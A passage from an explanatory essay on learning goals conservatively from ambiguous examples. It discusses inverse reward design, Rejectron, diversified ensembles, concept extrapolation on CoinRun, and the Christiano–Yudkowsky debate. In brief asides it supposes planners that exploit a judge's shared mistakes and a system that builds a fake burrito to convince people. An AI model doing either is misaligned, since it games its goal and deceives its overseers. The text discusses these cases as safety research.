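The same approach helps at the park gate, where a novelty detector had to be wrong about the cat in one of the two parks. The rules "dog" and "animal" disagree about the cat, and flagging that disagreement is correct in both parks because the flag means only that the examples don't settle the matter, so the keeper still has to decide.

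The most cautious policy is to admit only what every rule admits. With the first three rules, this adds 7, 11 and 17 to the original examples. Once the system allows the fourth rule, it admits nothing new. The problem is worse if the system allows every possible rule, because exactly half of the rules that fit a set of labelled images accept any given new image. The disagreement score is then the same for every new image.

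The hypotheses therefore need weights. If the four rules have weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, the rules that admit 11 have a total weight of 0.95, compared with 0.70 for 9 and 0.40 for 23. A system that requires a total of at least 0.9 would then admit 7, 11 and 17. The weights are a form of inductive bias, and different weights could give a different boundary from the same examples.

### A robot that has never seen lava

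*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a robot's reward function. In the paper's example, the designer, Alice, wants the robot to reach a target quickly, driving over dirt where possible and not over grass. She forgets that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally will use whatever value the function happens to give lava, and may drive into it.

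Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she tends to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If w is the function she wrote and w* is the one she really wants, then

P(w given w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a path the robot takes in the training environment when it follows w, and φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as the number of grass cells. E averages over the robot's possible paths, and β expresses how good a designer Alice is. No training path crosses lava, so the lava count is always 0 and the value of lava doesn't affect the formula's result. The robot therefore learns nothing about that value and keeps every possibility it started with.

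Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each dirt cell is worth −1. A short path crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses eight dirt cells. All lava cells have the same value, which is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The short path is then worth −4, 16 or 36 points, and the detour is always worth 12. A robot that maximises the average takes the short path, which averages 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case, which is the detour.

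Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because only differences in reward matter. If the designer sets the scale so that one action is worth 0 under every hypothesis, the robot will choose that action unless another is worth more under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the average features of the training paths worked best.

In simulated grid worlds, the cautious robot was substantially better at avoiding lava than the literal one, even when the robot received 50 raw measurements of each cell and no direct indicator of lava. All the methods did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The cautious robot then had to both find a simple reward that imitated the classifier's effects and work out what that reward left unspecified.

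Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot also avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar cells held gold worth 10 points each, the short path would be worth 36 points, and the robot would still take the detour. Here the method behaves just like a novelty detector, because the hypotheses disagree about every feature that never varied in training. A robot that also measured the colour of the sky would hesitate under an unusual sunset, unless someone had left sky colour out of the hypotheses.

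They expected that using this uncertainty well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions, since one answer could distinguish gold from lava. Later work kept much of the original set-up. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) again uses cautious planning over sampled reward functions.

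### Rejecting what a rival rule would change

A mathematical guarantee is possible if the learner receives a batch of unlabelled new inputs before it has to classify them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one for an algorithm called Rejectron.

1. Train a rule h that fits the labelled examples.
2. Find a rival rule that agrees with h on those examples but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
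3. Reject every input on which h and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

When the algorithm stops, h is wrong about at most a share ε of the batch. If h were wrong about more, the algorithm could have used the correct rule as the next rival, since that rule is allowed and fits the training examples, and it would not have stopped. This argument holds even if nobody knows which rival is correct.

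Rejectron also rejects few familiar inputs. Every rival agrees with h on all the training examples, so none of those examples falls in the rejected region. If a region contains none of thousands of random examples, it probably contains few later inputs from the same distribution.

With n labelled examples and n new inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of new inputs accepted and misclassified ≤ 2ε\*

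share of familiar inputs rejected ≤ ε\*

ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the allowed rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "every number between a and b", d is 2. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε\* is about 4.5%, so the error rate is at most about 8.9%. If the allowed rules include every finite list of numbers, d is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The rule "only these four" caused the same difficulty.

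The formula does not limit how many new inputs Rejectron rejects. If they don't overlap with the training distribution at all, it may reject every one. But it may also accept them all if no allowed rival labels them differently, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't lead to rejection.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for new inputs chosen by an adversary who knows h. Their result comes closer to premise 5 than most results about detectors, but it limits only the share of errors in a batch. If a planner submits a million plans and the limit is 1%, Rejectron may still accept up to 10,000 plans that h misjudges, and the planner could choose one of those.

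Their experiment provides little evidence about disagreement over labels. It used the simplest form of a variant that ignores labels and trains a classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs, which is in effect a novelty detector. After training on lower-case letters, the detector mostly rejected capitals, even though a capital A had the same label as a small a.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tests whether a change in the data is harmful by training rival classifiers to fit the familiar data while disagreeing with given labels on the new data.

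### Training networks to disagree

Training an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately, is an obvious way to get several hypotheses, but the networks may all learn the same shortcut. For example, in one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain as treatment. A network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. If every network in an ensemble does so, they will all wrongly agree that an untreated patient doesn't have a collapsed lung.

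Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train the hypotheses to differ. They use one network with several heads, which are separate output layers that share the same features. Every head has to fit the labelled examples. A penalty then pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. Training minimises

Σ fit(i) + λ₁ · Σ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ balance(i)

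where fit(i) is the prediction error of head i on the labelled examples, and I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is how much the prediction of one head tells us about the prediction of another. The last term stops a head from giving every new input the same label. Rewarding disagreement directly would not work as well. Two heads that always give opposite answers disagree completely, but they can do so by using the same feature in opposite ways.

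Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The two heads would then disagree about a cow in a desert, and a person's label for that picture would show which head to keep. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree and ask for labels for the highest-ranked ones.

In one test, the training pictures showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. The method used two heads and 16 extra labels to choose between them, and reached 82.4% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, or 36.0% with the same selection step. Agreement within an ordinary ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the training examples determine the answer.

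The test had one ambiguity, which the researchers had created, but the method also did well on a less artificial problem. It classified tumour images from a hospital not represented in the labelled data with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods.

Lee and colleagues need unlabelled data in which the competing features do not always occur together. If every unlabelled picture had also shown waterbirds on water, independent heads would not have separated the bird from the background. This is a serious limitation for a learned goal, because nobody has pictures of outcomes that no system has yet produced. Predictions from a world model might replace those pictures if they were accurate enough.

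*Agree to Disagree* (2022), developed at the same time, makes the members of an ensemble differ so that at least one should be close to the unknown correct rule. It also uses separate unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to do without such data.

### Concept extrapolation and the misplaced coin

Stuart Armstrong uses the term concept extrapolation for extending a concept to situations where its familiar features no longer go together. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes a system trained on pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". He argues that once the system gains the ability to change the words, it should generate more than one candidate for its goal, such as producing smiles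 or producing the word "happy".

The new data determine which candidates are worth separating. In Armstrong's example, each image shows one digit above another, and both are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also be used to classify the images. If new images show a 0 above a 1, the system needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. If they show digits made from mismatched halves, it needs finer distinctions.

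A system could combine the candidates instead of choosing one. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of their scores, which favours plans that do reasonably well on all of them. Suppose one plan scores 10 on the first candidate and 0.1 on the second, and another scores 3 on both. The first plan has the higher average, 5.05 against 3. But the logarithms of its scores add up to 0, while those of the second plan add up to about 2.2, so the system would choose the second plan.

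The host, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidates have nothing in common. A person who wants a high bank balance might always want it high, or might want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain (a record that keeps growing) reaches a certain length and low after that. Both goals fit everything the person has done so far, but once the blockchain reaches that length, no balance is good under both. Armstrong replied that his way of combining candidates was a placeholder, and that a system should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hints at it. This restriction is sensible, and without it every new day could be a reason for disagreement, but the system's designers have to supply it.

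Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tried its proprietary method, ACE, on CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report the result in *CoinRun*, so the measurement comes from the method's developers.

ACE first learned from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then recorded the first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with misplaced coins, without any reward. It used these images to produce two reward hypotheses, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at one picture for each and chose the coin hypothesis, and the agent trained on the new levels with that reward. Another version did not ask a person and maximised the average of the two hypotheses. The table shows the results on 50,000 levels.

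| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.7% |

A single question improved the result by more than six percentage points over the average. The question was also about the coin, whereas the novelty scores in Trinh and colleagues' experiment mostly triggered requests for help after the agent had passed it. But the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no figure for an agent trained on the new levels with the true reward, so it isn't clear how many of those misses came from difficult levels. Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent had also practised on the new levels, which may explain part of its lead.

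### When all the hypotheses are wrong

All these methods need their hypotheses to include the intended concept or something close to it. Suppose the person in the number example meant "odd numbers not divisible by 7", which also fits every answer. The system has only the first three rules, and all three include 7, so it finds no disagreement and doesn't flag 7, even though 7 is outside the goal.

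The hypotheses must also be able to express the property that matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would probably fail if it received each terrain type as amounts of red, green and blue. Its hypotheses are weighted sums of features, and no weighted sum of three colours is likely to match what Alice wants. Similarly, if a CoinRun agent's internal features leave out the coin, hypotheses built on those features can't disagree about getting it. ACE avoided this by working from the images.

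Neither a novelty detector nor hypotheses that depend only on a photograph can distinguish a poisoned burrito from a good one that looks identical. But if the system has a world model that predicts the burrito's contents, the hypotheses "looks like a burrito" and "is safe to eat" would disagree about a synthetic burrito that the model predicts is toxic. The designers wouldn't have to decide beforehand that toxicity matters, as long as the system kept one plausible hypothesis in which it does.

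A planner can still exploit mistakes that the hypotheses share. It may find an outcome that the intended goal excludes but all the hypotheses rate highly, so the disagreement score will be low.

### Disagreement that vanishes as data grow

Uncertainty about which rule is correct is called epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that it can't be the right quantity for out-of-distribution detection. They start from a standard formula that splits the uncertainty about a label y into two parts, where θ stands for the possible rules and H for entropy:

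H(average prediction) = average of H(prediction under θ) + I(y; θ)

The last term, the epistemic part, measures disagreement. Suppose two equally likely rules give an outcome a 95% and a 5% chance of meeting the goal. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.71. If both rules had given 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from disagreement.

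Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited training data, the learner's uncertainty about its parameters disappears and the last term falls to zero for every input. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so the term can't be measuring unfamiliarity. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that included uncertainty about the weights in its final layer. As the training data grew, the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a classifier with a single fixed set of weights.

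This is a good objection to using disagreement as a novelty score. But for a learned goal, it can be right for disagreement to vanish. If the examples have established that the goal is "all odd numbers", there is no reason to ask about 9^999, however strange it is.

More data should not settle a question that the data don't address. By Bayes' rule,

P(dog given data) / P(animal given data) = [P(dog) / P(animal)] × [P(data given dog) / P(data given animal)]

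If the rules "dog" and "animal" give the same label to every training picture, the last ratio is 1. A million more pictures of dogs and vehicles would not change the odds between the two rules. An ideal learner that considered both would stay uncertain about the cat, just as Alice's robot stays uncertain about lava after any number of maps without it.

If a learner becomes certain about the cat anyway, either its hypotheses never included both rules or its approximations lost one of them. The classifier that Li and colleagues tested could adjust only one layer on top of fixed features, which left so few possible rules that the data could narrow them down to almost one. Their test shows that a learner's certainty may reflect a narrow choice of hypotheses as much as the evidence. It measured how well the classifier detected unfamiliar images, so it doesn't show how often such a learner would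 misjudge a goal.

### What conservatism adds to uncertainty

If a system is properly uncertain about what "burrito" means, it may not need a separate rule to stay close to the examples. Christiano (2016) suggested that it should use a probability distribution over the possible meanings and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing possible. In the number example, the numbers most likely to be members are the four examples themselves, followed by 7, 11 and 17, so the system would already behave cautiously.

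Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches always agree. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative examples are stale ones. A system that maximises the probability of "burrito" might remove every trace of staleness and then make the burrito fresher than any of the examples. One of its hypotheses might be that a burrito can be too fresh, but he did not think this would necessarily stop it.

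An invented case shows how this could happen. One hypothesis, with a weight of 0.9, gives an ordinary burrito a 90% chance of being acceptable and an unnaturally fresh one a 100% chance. The other, with a weight of 0.1, gives them 90% and 20%. The weighted average is 90% for the ordinary burrito and 92% for the unnatural one, so the system makes the unnatural one. If it maximised the worst case instead, it would make the ordinary one, whose lowest score is 90% rather than 20%.

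Yudkowsky accepted that trying to satisfy all the hypotheses might amount to conservatism, given enough imagination in choosing them. But he thought engineering conservatism directly might still be easier, at least for systems not far beyond human ability. Christiano saw a strong case for leaving conservatism to the learning algorithm if people could build the burrito judge he had proposed. The worst-case rule doesn't settle their disagreement, because it rules out everything new if the hypotheses include "only these examples".

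Yudkowsky also imagined a system that learns how people classify burritos and then makes a weird object whose appearance fully convinces them that it is a burrito. A disagreement score might flag this object, since it wouldn't count as a burrito under a hypothesis about edible food. But the system would then refer the question to a person, who would look at the object and say it was a burrito.
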